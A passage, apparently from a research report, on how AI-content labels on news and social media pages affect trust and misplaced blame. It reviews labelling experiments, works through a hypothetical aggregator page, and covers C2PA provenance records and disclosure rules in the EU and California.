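Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had a similar experience in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*. They told 40 people to read the disclosure at the top of each news article, but six later said they hadn't noticed or read it in at least one session. The researchers excluded all six. These participants were paid and had been told to read the disclosure, so a much larger share of people scrolling on a phone presumably overlook labels.

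The people left out of the experiments are the ones most likely to blame the wrong person, so the results mostly show what happens once readers have taken in the label, which is the hardest part to achieve.

Without a label, readers guess who or what made the work, and their guesses may depend on whether they like it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tended to credit the art they liked to humans, whoever or whatever had made it. If news readers do the same, a tasteless poll should make them suspect AI, which would help the reporter whose article appears beside it. Participants in the Kansas byline study who disliked the writing did blame AI. But the reader who wanted the Guardian's reporter sacked plainly disliked the poll and blamed a human for it. The art study couldn't establish whether people thought a human had made a work because they liked it, or liked it because they thought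 a human had made it.

### What a label costs the work it covers

Toff and Simon's *Or they could just not use it?* describes an early experiment in which 1,483 Americans each read one AI-written article, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of world leaders or a criminal investigation of the US president's son. More than 80% of participants wanted news organisations to alert readers when they use AI. But those who saw an AI label trusted the organisation less, rating its trustworthiness at 5.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.9 among those who saw no label. The label made no significant difference to how accurate or fair participants found the article.

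Participants therefore thought less of the organisation without finding more fault with its work. This effect was concentrated among those who generally trusted the news and knew most about how journalists work. Such people are probably a newspaper's regular readers in real life. The outlet was invented, so participants had no earlier opinion of it. Its name, "Intelligent Press", may also have made some of them think of AI even without a label.

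When the article ended with a list of the sources the AI had used, the label reduced trust in the outlet only slightly. The list helps whoever publishes the AI's text, but it does so by putting other publishers' names next to that text. If the text is false, angry readers could blame those publishers, who weren't involved. Toff and Simon didn't test articles with errors, so it is unknown how often readers would do this.

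*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with a total of 4,976 people in the US and the UK. In the first, participants rated either the accuracy of 16 headlines or their willingness to share them, on a scale from 1 to 6. An AI label lowered the ratings of AI-written headlines by 0.17 points, compared with 0.56 points for a label marking a headline as false. The AI label lowered the ratings of human-written headlines by about as much, between 0.12 and 0.20 points. A journalist whose headline was labeled as AI-generated by mistake would lose a little credibility even if the headline was accurate, because the label lowered the ratings of true headlines too.

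The second experiment gave some participants a definition of "AI-generated". One group learned that a journalist had chosen the topic and written the article, and AI had only improved the style. Another learned that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. The label had no significant effect on either group. A third group learned that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, and their ratings fell about as much as those of people who had received no definition. Without a definition, people apparently take "AI-generated" to mean that AI did the whole job.

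These opt-in samples consisted of people who had signed up for online studies and may have differed from the general public. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt's *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) instead used a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Participants read an article about universal basic income on a page designed to look like BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy. It had no significant effect on support for the policy or on general worry about online misinformation, so the harm was mostly limited to the labelled article.

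Wang and colleagues also gave some participants a short explanation of generative AI beforehand. This made the label less damaging, though they had expected the opposite. Their figures imply that the label lowered scores by roughly 0.24 points among people who hadn't read the explanation and 0.08 among those who had. They ran the survey in mid-2024, when about half of the people they asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. The label's effect may well be smaller now that the technology is familiar.

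The results of Prajod and colleagues suggest that more explanation is not always better. Their participants read articles with no disclosure, and then articles with either a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. The detailed version listed what the AI had done, stated that a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. Participants would have subscribed to the outlet after 50% of sessions with no disclosure, 44% with one line and 28% with the detailed version. Trust in lifestyle articles also fell significantly, but only with the detailed version.

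The analysis included only 34 people, so the overall drop in subscriptions could be due to chance. Everyone also read the undisclosed articles first, so boredom may have played a part. But the result is compatible with Altay and Gilardi's if readers judge the explanation against what they would otherwise have assumed. Someone who sees "AI-generated" and imagines full automation will be relieved to learn that AI only polished the style. A one-line disclosure about "an extra layer" of editing suggests very little AI, so readers may think worse of the article when they learn that AI also helped with structure, language and fact-checking.

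About two-thirds of the participants still preferred the detailed version. Some found the one-line version unclear about what the AI had contributed, and wanted the missing address for reporting errors, which they saw as a sign of accountability. An address like this might reduce misplaced blame more than the rest of the disclosure, since it gives an angry reader someone to write to. On a composite page, the address would have to belong to whoever added the AI output, not to the reporter.

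Readers don't necessarily dislike AI's prose when they don't know where it came from. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found no general loss of trust in unlabelled posts that AI had altered. The penalty in the labelling experiments thus comes mainly from what readers believe about the text's origin, and a false belief can lead to as large a penalty as a true one.

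### What disclosure costs a person

A label on a news article mostly affects an organisation, while a disclosure in an email or job application affects the person who makes it. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) studied disclosures by people including supervisors, professors and artists across a range of tasks. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, they ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants and consistently found that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI.

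The wording of the disclosure didn't prevent the loss, and neither did making disclosure compulsory. People with a favourable view of technology still penalised the user, but less. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to legitimacy, meaning whether people regard the behaviour as proper for someone in that role. As Sahebi and colleagues explain this argument, observers can't tell which parts of the task the person did or who is responsible for the result, and this uncertainty counts against the person.

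Staying silent is a gamble, because Schilke and Reimann also found that people lost even more trust in a user whom someone else exposed. Suppose that disclosure costs someone 4 points of trust on some scale and exposure costs 10. (These numbers are invented.) On average, silence is cheaper as long as the chance of exposure is below

4 ÷ 10 = 40%.

Many uses of AI in writing are very hard to detect, so a purely self-interested person will often not disclose them. Sahebi and colleagues call the problem a "disclosure paradox". Their participants thought it important to disclose AI use, but rated messages involving AI as less trustworthy, less authentic and less useful.

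Someone who didn't use AI can't make this choice, because they have no AI use to disclose or hide. If a platform wrongly puts an AI label on a photographer's picture, or a code editor wrongly credits Copilot, it looks to others as if the person hid their AI use and was exposed. That person could then suffer the larger penalty without having used AI. This is an inference, since Schilke and Reimann's experiments concerned people who had used AI, but observers who don't know the label is wrong have no reason to react differently.

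### Thanks, apologies, brags and blame

Although disclosure generally lowers trust, it might still soften people's judgment of someone whose message is unpleasant. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, tested this in two experiments with 399 people in total. Participants imagined organising a neighbourhood event with a friend called John, who then sent them a message. For some participants, the message ended with a note that John had written parts of it with AI's help.

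In the first experiment, participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to communicate as John had. The researchers calculated how strongly the message indicated warmth as

warm rating ÷ (warm rating + cold rating).

If someone gives a warm person 6 and a cold person 2, the score is 6 ÷ (6 + 2) = 0.75. A score of 0.5 means the message gives no evidence either way. John's apology averaged 0.75 without the AI label and 0.50 with it. A message in which John blamed the participant averaged 0.39 without the label and 0.50 with it, but this second change could have been due to chance.

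The second experiment added a thank-you message and a brag, and asked participants to rate John's warmth directly, from 1 to 7.

| John's message | Warmth without AI label | Warmth with AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks the participant | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apologises | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Brags | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blames the participant | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label clearly made John seem less warm when he gave thanks or apologised. The small increases in warmth when he bragged or blamed weren't statistically significant. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that a label dampens whatever a message reveals about its sender, good or bad. The experiments support this for kind messages, but not yet for unkind ones. With about 35 people in each group, they could have missed a modest softening. A simpler explanation is that thanks and apologies matter partly because they take effort, and AI reduces the effort. Nobody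 gets credit for the effort of bragging, so the label has less effect.

In this experiment, John expresses blame rather than receiving it, but the results are still relevant to people who have to answer for a fault. Someone who apologises for an AI error should probably write the apology without AI. If AI has made a person's message harsher, they can't count on a label to excuse it, especially when the label covers "parts of this message" and the recipient can't tell whether the harsh sentence is one of them.

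### What a label does to the work beside it

A label on one item may also change how readers see items without one. This effect first drew attention in research on fact-checking. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) showed people true and false headlines, with warnings on some of the false ones. People judged the false headlines without warnings to be more accurate than when no headlines had warnings. They apparently assumed that someone had checked those headlines and found nothing wrong. According to Engineers Ireland's *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news*, the two experiments had 6,739 participants, and adding "Verified" tags to true stories eliminated the problem.

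AI labels could create a similar false impression about authorship. If one poll on a news site has an AI label and another AI-written poll doesn't, readers may conclude that the newsroom wrote the unlabelled poll. Platforms miss many items. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which only 61% of test uploads with standard AI markers received a label. Platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified.

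It is possible to work out how much a missing label reveals. Suppose that half of the items in a feed are AI-made, and that the platform labels a share *s* of them and never labels human work by mistake. The share of unlabelled items that are nevertheless AI-made is

(1 − *s*) ÷ (2 − *s*).

A reader who treats every unlabelled item as human-made would be wrong 28% of the time if *s* is 61%, and 40% of the time if *s* is 33%. A person whose name is near one of those items could take the blame.

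There is evidence against this worry. Altay and Gilardi found no effect of AI labels on unlabelled headlines in either experiment, and trust in journalists didn't fall. They suggest that people already expect unlabelled headlines to be human-made, in which case labels elsewhere can't strengthen that expectation much. But they measured perceived accuracy and willingness to share, so participants might have changed their minds about who wrote the unlabelled headlines without rating them differently.

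A different effect on neighbouring work appears when people think AI made only some of what they are looking at. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people judged hosts on Airbnb, a website for short-term rentals, from their written profiles. According to *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024), participants trusted the hosts about equally whether they thought AI had written all the profiles or none. But when they thought the set was mixed, they trusted the hosts with supposedly AI-written profiles less. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) adds that humans had written these profiles.

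Perhaps readers learn little about a host from AI use when every host relies on it, but see it as a lack of effort when some hosts write their own profiles. Altay and Gilardi describe an experiment by Longoni and colleagues that fits this pattern. Human-written headlines labeled as AI lost 1.9 percentage points of perceived accuracy when participants saw only one kind of label, and 3.6 points when they saw both "AI" and "human" labels.

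A composite page mixes AI and human work, so a columnist with a stiff, formal style may attract more suspicion on a site that also publishes AI summaries than on a site without any AI. Mitrevska and colleagues see a case for labelling human-made content as well as AI content, which would help the columnist and resembles the "Verified" tags that worked for headlines. But Longoni's result suggests that labelling both may sharpen the contrast between them and increase the penalty for anyone whose work is labelled as AI by mistake.

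### When the picture has a label and the story doesn't

The most useful experiment for a reporter whose article appears beside labelled AI output tested labels on pictures. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the EU and the US. Each post paired a human-made or AI-generated picture with a true or false claim. One group saw no labels, a second saw an AI label on every AI-generated picture, and a third group saw labels that were wrong for one in three posts. Participants judged whether each claim was true.

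Labels helped participants reject false claims with AI pictures, which they did 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. But participants who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures. They were treating the label as evidence about the claim, although it was only about the picture. Overall, labels made participants slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their average score fell from 0.47 to 0.41, where zero means no ability to tell them apart.

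For a reporter, the loss of belief in true claims is the more worrying result. Suppose a newspaper's picture desk illustrates an accurate article with an AI image and labels the image properly. Some readers will believe the article less, even though the reporter didn't choose the picture. The experiment shows that a label on one part of a page can affect belief in another part. It doesn't show how the label affects opinions of the writer, since the researchers blurred the names of the people who posted and nobody rated those people.

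Photographers face a different risk. If labels on other pictures make a false claim more believable when it appears with a human-made picture, someone spreading a lie has a reason to use a real photograph. Readers who later discover the lie may find only the photographer's name under the picture.

Wrong labels didn't stop people from relying on labels. Before the survey, Höltervennhoff and colleagues held group discussions with 18 people, a few of whom were surprised to learn that a human-made picture could get an AI label. Half of the participants worried more about unlabelled AI pictures than about mislabelled human ones. They did recognise that a mistaken label could lead to false accusations against an artist, and one group wanted a way for creators to appeal. A few also said that repeated errors would lower their trust in the source of a post, such as a newspaper, even if the platform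 had added the labels.

### Which part does the label cover?

Many of these drawbacks arise from the scope problem, in which a label doesn't make clear which part of the page it refers to. An "AI-assisted" notice at the top of an article might refer to the headline, the summary, a translated quotation or every word. Wang and colleagues used a label that mentioned only a "report", but they meant it to cover both the text and the accompanying picture. On a real page with such a label, readers would have no way of knowing whether a photographer had taken the picture.

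People who publish their own work worry about this. LeeYouk interviewed two content creators before designing a new labelling system. One had used AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a page layout and hadn't disclosed it, partly for fear that viewers would assume the entire post was AI-made and scroll past. The other described the backlash against an artist who had used AI to adjust the colours of an animation, and felt that a general AI label had overshadowed the rest of the artist's work. Two interviews can't show how common the problem is, but Altay and Gilardi's finding about full automation suggests that the creators' fears are realistic.

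An obvious solution is to mark the exact area AI made or changed. LeeYouk tried this with 15 creators, who each posted three pictures about a conflict and could draw around the AI-made region. The results were inconsistent, even though the creators had received a description of how AI was used.

| Picture | Marked nearly all of it | Marked part of it | Marked nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airstrike, fully AI-generated | 6 | 3 | 6 |
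| Gravesite photograph, enhanced with AI | 4 | 4 | 7 |

Some creators also chose odd descriptions of what the AI had done. One selected "audio cleanup" for all three still pictures. Drawing was optional and the pictures weren't the participants' own, so people might take more care with their own work. Still, a precise label can be wrong, and it may then mislead viewers more than a vague one because it looks more authoritative.

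To place blame, readers need to know whose AI was used as well as which part it made. The label on the poll beside the Guardian's report made the second fairly clear, but the words "Insights from AI" left open whose AI it was. A reader could reasonably suppose it was the Guardian's. The Los Angeles Times's fuller label avoided this problem.

The earlier example with 10,000 readers helps to show how much this omission could matter. In that example, a more prominent label reduced the share of readers who missed it from 70% to 20%, and the number who blamed the publisher fell from 3,240 to 1,640. This assumed that everyone who saw the label realised that the publisher hadn't made the poll. Suppose instead that half of the 8,000 readers who see the prominent label think that the publisher ran the AI, and that half of those blame it:

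- 2,000 blame the publisher because they think it ran the AI.
- 800 missed the label, assume the publisher made the poll and blame it.
- 440 of the remaining 4,400 blame it through spillover.

The total is 3,240 again. In this invented example, leaving out whose AI made the poll cancels the whole benefit of making the label easier to see.

### Is a vague label better than none?

Labels may affect blame and trust differently, and the experiments offer little direct evidence on blame. The table shows what the researchers mainly asked participants to judge.

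| Researchers | What participants judged |
|---|---|
| Toff and Simon | Trustworthiness of the outlet, accuracy and fairness of the article |
| Altay and Gilardi | Accuracy of headlines, willingness to share them |
| Wang and colleagues | Accuracy of the article, interest in and support for the policy, worry about misinformation |
| Prajod and colleagues | Trust in the article and outlet, whether to check sources or subscribe |
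| Schilke and Reimann | Trust in the person who used AI |
| Sahebi and colleagues | Trustworthiness and authenticity of the writer, usefulness of the message |
| Khadpe and colleagues | Warmth and competence of the sender |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | Whether a claim was true |

None of these is blame for a fault. The closest evidence is the experiment by Earp and colleagues, in which using a chatbot didn't reduce the blame on a blogger who published disinformation. The experiment doesn't show whether a label protects someone who hasn't used AI.

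One argument for labels is that without them, a reader who sees a bad poll has little reason to suspect anyone except the newspaper, and a wrongly accused reporter has nothing on the page to point to. Most people want labels, some laws now require them, and they reduce trust only slightly on average, by about three percentage points in Altay and Gilardi's experiments. Vague labels also lead some readers to look further. In the experiment by Prajod and colleagues, participants asked to see an article's source 31% of the time with no disclosure and 42% of the time with a one-line disclosure, though they gave curiosity as the reason more often than distrust.

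The case against vague labels is that they hurt the wrong people. People who disclose their AI use lose trust even if they used it only for spelling, while people who hide it lose none unless someone finds out. Some people who didn't use AI at all lose trust too. The detection software that LeeYouk tested wrongly flagged 9 of 200 real pictures as AI-made, and missed 92 of 200 that AI had made or edited. According to Mitrevska and colleagues, viewers who can't tell real faces from AI-generated ones have little basis for rejecting a wrong label, so a photographer whose real picture was flagged would have to persuade them with other evidence.

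The effect of a label on blame also depends on how often the AI makes errors. Suppose a site puts "This page contains AI content" on all 200 articles that a reporter writes in a year, because each has an AI-written summary. If one summary contains a serious error, the label may spare the reporter some blame on that page. On the other 199, readers had nothing to blame the reporter for, and some now wrongly think that AI wrote the article. The label becomes worse for the reporter as the AI becomes more reliable, because it explains fewer errors while still casting doubt on just as many articles.

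A vague label is therefore probably better than none for an uninvolved reporter on a page with an obvious AI fault, and worse on most other pages. The site can't know in advance which pages will have a fault, but it knows that AI wrote the summary and not the article. It can label only the summary and name the company that produced it. This would take a few more words and would also show readers that the site chose to publish the summary, which may be one reason companies prefer to write only "AI".

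## Which page designs and provenance records protect uninvolved people?

A site that adds AI items to other people's work knows which items its AI made, so besides labeling them, it can choose where each one goes, whose name appears on it and who receives complaints about it. A hypothetical news page makes these choices easier to compare.

### A library story with four AI items

Dayfeed, an aggregator, republishes a report from a local newspaper, the Northgate Courier. Joan Pike wrote the report and Tom Ellery took the photograph. The Courier's headline was "Council delays vote on closing Eastfield library", but Dayfeed's AI has changed it to "Eastfield library to close". Under Pike's byline the AI has added a short summary, in the same typeface as the article, with a closing date that it made up. It has widened Ellery's photograph to fit the layout by inventing a row of empty shelves, but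 the credit still reads "Photo: Tom Ellery". Beside the article is a poll with the question "Will anyone miss this library?"

A notice at the foot of the page reads "This page contains AI content". The link for reporting errors opens an email to the Courier. A librarian angry about any of this will find Pike, Ellery and the Courier named on the page, although none of them made, ordered or approved the AI's work.

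### Borders, names and labels

Dayfeed could start by putting a border and its own name on every AI item. This mainly prevents misattribution. The separation may also reduce spillover, as it did in Goren and Todorov's experiments with faces, though bylines may work differently. The poll beside the Guardian's report had a border, but its label didn't identify whose AI had made it. Dayfeed's label could read "Dayfeed made this poll with AI."

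"Dayfeed, not the article's publisher, made this poll with AI" is probably a better label than "Joan Pike had no part in this poll". It gives readers nearly as much information without printing her name inside the poll's border. Keeping her name out matters because disclaimers didn't fully work in the face experiments. This is a guess about wording, and a busy site could easily test it.

The notice at the foot of the page doesn't make clear which items it covers, so some readers will suspect Pike of publishing an AI-written article. Moving the notice onto each AI item removes that cause of suspicion. A label on the widened photograph might still make some readers doubt Pike's report, because picture labels made some readers doubt true claims in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues.

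### Headlines and photographs

A reader who taps the headline "Eastfield library to close" and finds a story about a delayed vote may well think that Pike exaggerated. PCMag's reporter faced the same risk over the drone-ban headline.

If Dayfeed keeps the original headline visible and puts any AI text below it under Dayfeed's name, readers can see when the two disagree. The Discover cases make this plausible, but they don't show how many readers would compare the two. It also helps only when the publisher's headline is accurate.

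The photograph is a harder case because nobody can tell from it that the shelves are false. A rule against AI edits under a person's name without their consent would keep the shelves out of the photograph. GitHub moved in this direction when it stopped Copilot from adding tips to programmers' pull requests.

If Ellery sees the finished wider picture and approves it, he is no longer uninvolved, and readers can fairly ask why he didn't notice the shelves. But this is unreasonable if his only consent was a contract he signed years ago that allowed any edit by any partner, because he then takes on blame without gaining any control. Consent should apply to a particular edit that the person has seen.

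### Refusals, complaints and corrections

Pike might not want a poll beside her report, no matter how clearly Dayfeed labels it. A right to refuse AI items would protect her even from readers who would blame her despite knowing who made the poll, because the poll wouldn't appear there.

Microsoft showed that removal is practical when it switched off its polls, and Google already lets publishers opt out of its AI features. Neither company gave individual reporters that choice.

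How well a right to object protects an author depends largely on the default. If Dayfeed adds polls unless an author objects, a critic can say that Pike could have prevented the poll and didn't. The right would then have made her partly responsible for something she may never have seen. Her silence can't count against her if Dayfeed adds nothing until she agrees.

Complaints about Dayfeed's AI currently go to the Courier, which can't fix the AI. Each AI item needs its own link to Dayfeed. Readers angry enough to complain would learn who made the summary when they clicked "Tell Dayfeed about a problem with this summary". The link should also get faults removed sooner than Microsoft's poll, which stayed up for four days. Some participants in the experiment by Prajod and colleagues wanted an address like this, though the researchers didn't measure blame.

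When Dayfeed removes a faulty item, it should leave a correction in the same place. Microsoft only took its poll down, so the critical comments stayed on the page with nothing to clear the reporter. A correction on the page won't reach people who never come back, so if Dayfeed sent the false headline as a phone alert, it should send the correction to the same phones. It should also act quickly, before readers forget where they read the story.

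The table shows the library page before and after these changes.

| Part of the page | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | "Eastfield library to close" | The Courier's headline, with no AI version in its place |
| Summary | Under Pike's byline, in the article's typeface | In a separate box headed "Dayfeed made this summary with AI" |
| Photograph | Widened with invented shelves and credited to Ellery | Ellery's original, with blank margins |
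| Poll | Beside the article | None, because Pike hasn't agreed to one |
| AI notice | At the foot of the page, covering everything | On the summary only |
| Error link | Goes to the Courier | One link to the Courier for the article and one to Dayfeed for the summary |
| Correction | None | In the summary's box: "Dayfeed's AI gave a false closing date here until 3 pm" |

### How Content Credentials work

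Page design protects Ellery only while his photograph is on the page. Someone can save the widened version and post it elsewhere, without Dayfeed's labels but with Ellery's name in the caption. Content Credentials keep a provenance record with the file. They follow a technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations. If Ellery's camera and Dayfeed's software both support the standard, it works like this:

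1. The camera takes the picture and writes statements about it, such as the time and the model of the camera.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed the picture, and adds the hash to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate links the key to a known organisation, such as the camera's maker.
4. It stores the signed record in the picture's file.
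5. When Dayfeed's software widens the picture, it signs a second record stating that generative AI added to the image. It keeps the camera's record as part of the history.
6. A reader's app recalculates the hash, checks the signatures and displays the history.

A successful check proves that the holder of the key signed these statements about this exact picture, and that nobody has changed the picture or the statements since. It doesn't prove the statements are true. LeeYouk makes the same distinction between verifying where a picture came from and establishing that it is accurate. For example, someone could photograph an AI-generated image on a screen, and the camera would correctly record that it had taken a photograph.

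A missing provenance record doesn't prove anything either. Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out that taking a screenshot removes the record, and that platforms that don't support the standard may strip it.

Even so, the standard helps protect Ellery. The second record shows that the shelves came from Dayfeed's software. If Dayfeed leaves that record out, Ellery still has his original file, with a signed record of the picture as the camera took it. He can show it to an editor who suspects him of faking the scene. Readers who see only the altered copy won't know about the original unless he or the Courier publishes it.

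Content Credentials suit a photograph because it is one file with fixed contents, which a news page usually isn't. Dayfeed may take the article from the Courier, the headline from an AI system and the poll from another part of its own site, and arrange them differently for each reader. Every item would need its own record, and the reader's browser would have to show which record belonged to which item. If somebody copies a paragraph into an email, a record stored in the page's file isn't copied with it.

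The Courier could still sign its headline and article together. An app could then confirm that the newspaper had published those exact words, and a reader could discover that "Eastfield library to close" wasn't among them. But the reader would have to suspect the headline before checking it, and the signed article wouldn't identify who made the poll beside it.

### What platforms do with provenance records

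Readers also have to see the record. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested whether four large platforms act on the signals in AI-generated files. On 21 September 2026 they used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street. They uploaded the files from new accounts and checked for automatic labels 24 hours later. On YouTube they uploaded only the eight videos, as Shorts.

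| Platform | Uploads | Labelled as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 17 | 14 | 82% |
| YouTube | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| TikTok | 17 | 10 | 59% |
| X | 17 | 7 | 41% |
| All four | 59 | 36 | 61% |

Two of the files, from a tool called Luma, carried only a visible watermark. Excluding those files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads (65%), so they missed about a third of the uploads that carried machine-readable signals. TikTok and YouTube both say they look for C2PA data, but neither labelled any of the files from OpenAI's tools, which contained it.

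Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded the posts and found that the platforms had stripped most of the original signals. The main exceptions were signals that OpenAI's and Google's verification tools could still detect. Only TikTok consistently wrote its AI label into the downloaded file. If Ellery's widened photograph passed through one of the other platforms, the record that would clear him could easily be gone by the time someone accused him.

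The test used one prompt on one day, and platforms change their systems often. All the files came from AI tools, so the results don't show how often a platform wrongly labels a real photograph. Instagram and TikTok show whether the uploader or the platform added a label, so viewers of a wrongly labeled photograph can see that the photographer didn't declare it to be AI-made.

### Two designs that record more than "AI"

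*Unspectacular Feed*, a prototype that LeeYouk built at the MIT Media Lab, asks uploaders to explain what they did. They must choose a technique, and can give its purpose, name the AI model, attach the source image and prompts, and draw around the altered region. Viewers can open this record, or blur the AI-made regions and read the uploader's explanation over them. If the uploader changes the disclosure, the earlier version stays visible.

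A detector also checks each picture, and the post then carries one of three labels: "Disclosed by Uploader", "Possible AI Involvement" or "No AI involvement detected". Separating a person's statement from a detector's estimate should help anyone the detector wrongly flags, and 14 of the 15 viewers in the study said they understood the difference. The third label is riskier because the detector missed 65 of 100 partly AI-edited pictures in LeeYouk's own test. If Dayfeed used this system, the false shelves could easily appear under Ellery's name with "No AI involvement detected" above them.

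Viewers in LeeYouk often judged the disclosure and the picture separately. In 26 of 135 ratings, they were comfortable with the disclosure but had little trust in the picture's authenticity. A person named beside a faulty item would benefit if readers judged the person and the item separately too. However, the uploaders had posted the AI pictures themselves, and no viewer rated an uninvolved person. LeeYouk also left out AI pictures that the detector had missed.

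Writing tools need a different approach because there is no region to outline. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) asked 176 people to write an email without AI, a proposal with AI suggestions and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI coach called Emma. The editor made suggestions only when the writer asked. Each was at most one sentence long and appeared in grey until the writer accepted or ignored it. For half the participants, the AI imitated a sample of their own writing.

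On a seven-point scale, participants felt about 1.0 point less ownership of the proposal than of the email, and 0.85 points less of the cover letter. Some of this may reflect the type of document and not the AI, since nobody wrote the same document both with and without help. Imitating the writer's style restored about 0.43 points. From these results Zhang and colleagues derive five design patterns:

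- Offer help only when the writer asks.
- Keep suggestions short.
- Match the writer's own style.
- Help the writer to keep the audience in mind.
- Mark AI text while the writer is deciding whether to use it.

These patterns aim to preserve writers' feeling of authorship, which is different from accurately recording who wrote what. Participants felt more ownership when the AI imitated their style, but their texts also contained about five percentage points more AI wording. Stronger feelings of ownership may still be useful if they make writers more willing to take responsibility for what they publish. In the experiment by Li, Liang and colleagues, people who started from ChatGPT's draft were less willing to do so.

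For a co-author or an editor, the biggest weakness is that accepted suggestions turn from grey to black, like the rest of the text. The grey marking helps the writer decide whether to accept a suggestion, but an editor who later finds a false sentence can't see whether it began as a suggestion. A tool could show readers black text and store the grey marking in a history that the writer can open, which would also help writers who have forgotten which ideas were theirs.

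### What the law requires a page to say

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required several kinds of AI disclosure since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generative AI systems must mark their output in a machine-readable form. Organisations that use these systems ("deployers") must visibly disclose deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Providers of systems already on the market had a grace period for marking output, which ended on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies.

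The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the article. They aren't binding, but they help predict what would happen if Dayfeed showed the original library page in the EU. Dayfeed decided to use the AI, so it would be the deployer and Pike would have nothing to disclose. A platform that only spreads other people's AI content isn't a deployer.

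- **Summary:** it needs a label. The guidelines give almost the same example, an AI summary of a human-written article about a town council's decision.
- **Headline:** it probably needs a label too, since it informs the public about a council decision, though the guidelines don't discuss AI headlines directly.
- **Photograph:** it probably counts as a deepfake, because the invented shelves make a real place look different and appear authentic.
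- **Poll:** it may need no label, because a short text that doesn't communicate "knowledge, opinions or facts" falls outside the rule.

The last result is awkward because Microsoft's poll about Lilie James's death was also a short question. On this reading, the best-documented case of misplaced blame on a composite page might not have needed an AI label.

The required labels also don't have to name Dayfeed. The disclosure has to make clear that AI generated or manipulated the content, and it has to be easy to notice. The guidelines rule out information that people can easily miss, so the notice at the foot of the library page might not comply, and neither might one that readers see only after tapping "See more". But a prominent "AI-generated" label could comply and still leave readers to assume that the AI was the Courier's.

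The guidelines come closest to calling for a name in an exception to AI labelling. Text needs no AI label if a person has properly reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission wants the identity and contact details of the responsible person or organisation to be public and easy to find, but accepts putting them in a website's terms and conditions. So the guidance on naming someone applies where readers see no AI label, and the name can be on a page that few of them open. Dayfeed couldn't rely on the Courier's editors to claim this exception, because it no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after an editor has approved the text.

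Under one stronger rule in the guidelines, providers should design AI agents that deal directly with people to disclose whom they act for. A similar rule for AI items on news pages would solve much of the problem.

A voluntary code of practice from June 2026 requires deployers to use the European Commission's AI icon or an equivalent where a visual label is possible, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, adds that signatories must place labels where people notice them under normal conditions. This placement helps readers who would otherwise miss a label, but an AI icon alone doesn't tell them whose AI it was.

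California's AI Transparency Act covers less of the page because it doesn't apply to text. Of Dayfeed's four items, only the photograph could fall under it. According to LeeYouk's summary of the main duties, providers must put hidden disclosures in AI-generated pictures, video and audio, and offer users a visible one. The Act applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users, and a 2025 amendment delayed its start from January to 2 August 2026.

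The hidden disclosure includes the name of the company that provides the AI system. If Dayfeed had used another company's image generator, the record would identify that company and not the site that chose to widen the picture. From 1 January 2027, the amendment also requires large platforms to show users when a file carries a provenance record, and bars them from knowingly removing it. That should reduce the losses that Rijsbosch and colleagues found, at least in California.

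So neither law requires an ordinary news page to identify who is responsible for an AI item. Dayfeed could comply with both and still have Pike's name be the most prominent one near its mistakes.

### Clutter, cost, privacy and false records

Some of these measures take up space, which is scarce on a phone. A card with two headlines, a label, an owner's name and a complaint link would be hard to read, and people may stop noticing labels that appear everywhere. More detail can also backfire, as it may have in the experiment by Prajod and colleagues. Dayfeed could put the owner's name on the item and show everything else only when the reader taps it. It could also publish fewer AI items. The redesigned library page has less on it than the original, because the poll and the false headline are gone.

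Detailed records also take time to write. Creators in LeeYouk's study spent a median of about 17 minutes in the app to post three pictures, or nearly six minutes each. At that rate, a newspaper that ran 100 AI-edited pictures a day would need more than nine hours of work to describe them. The creators were new to the system and their time included waiting and pauses, so practice would presumably make them faster. An aggregator has less to do because its software can already identify which items its AI made and add the company's name automatically, but it needs staff to answer complaints.

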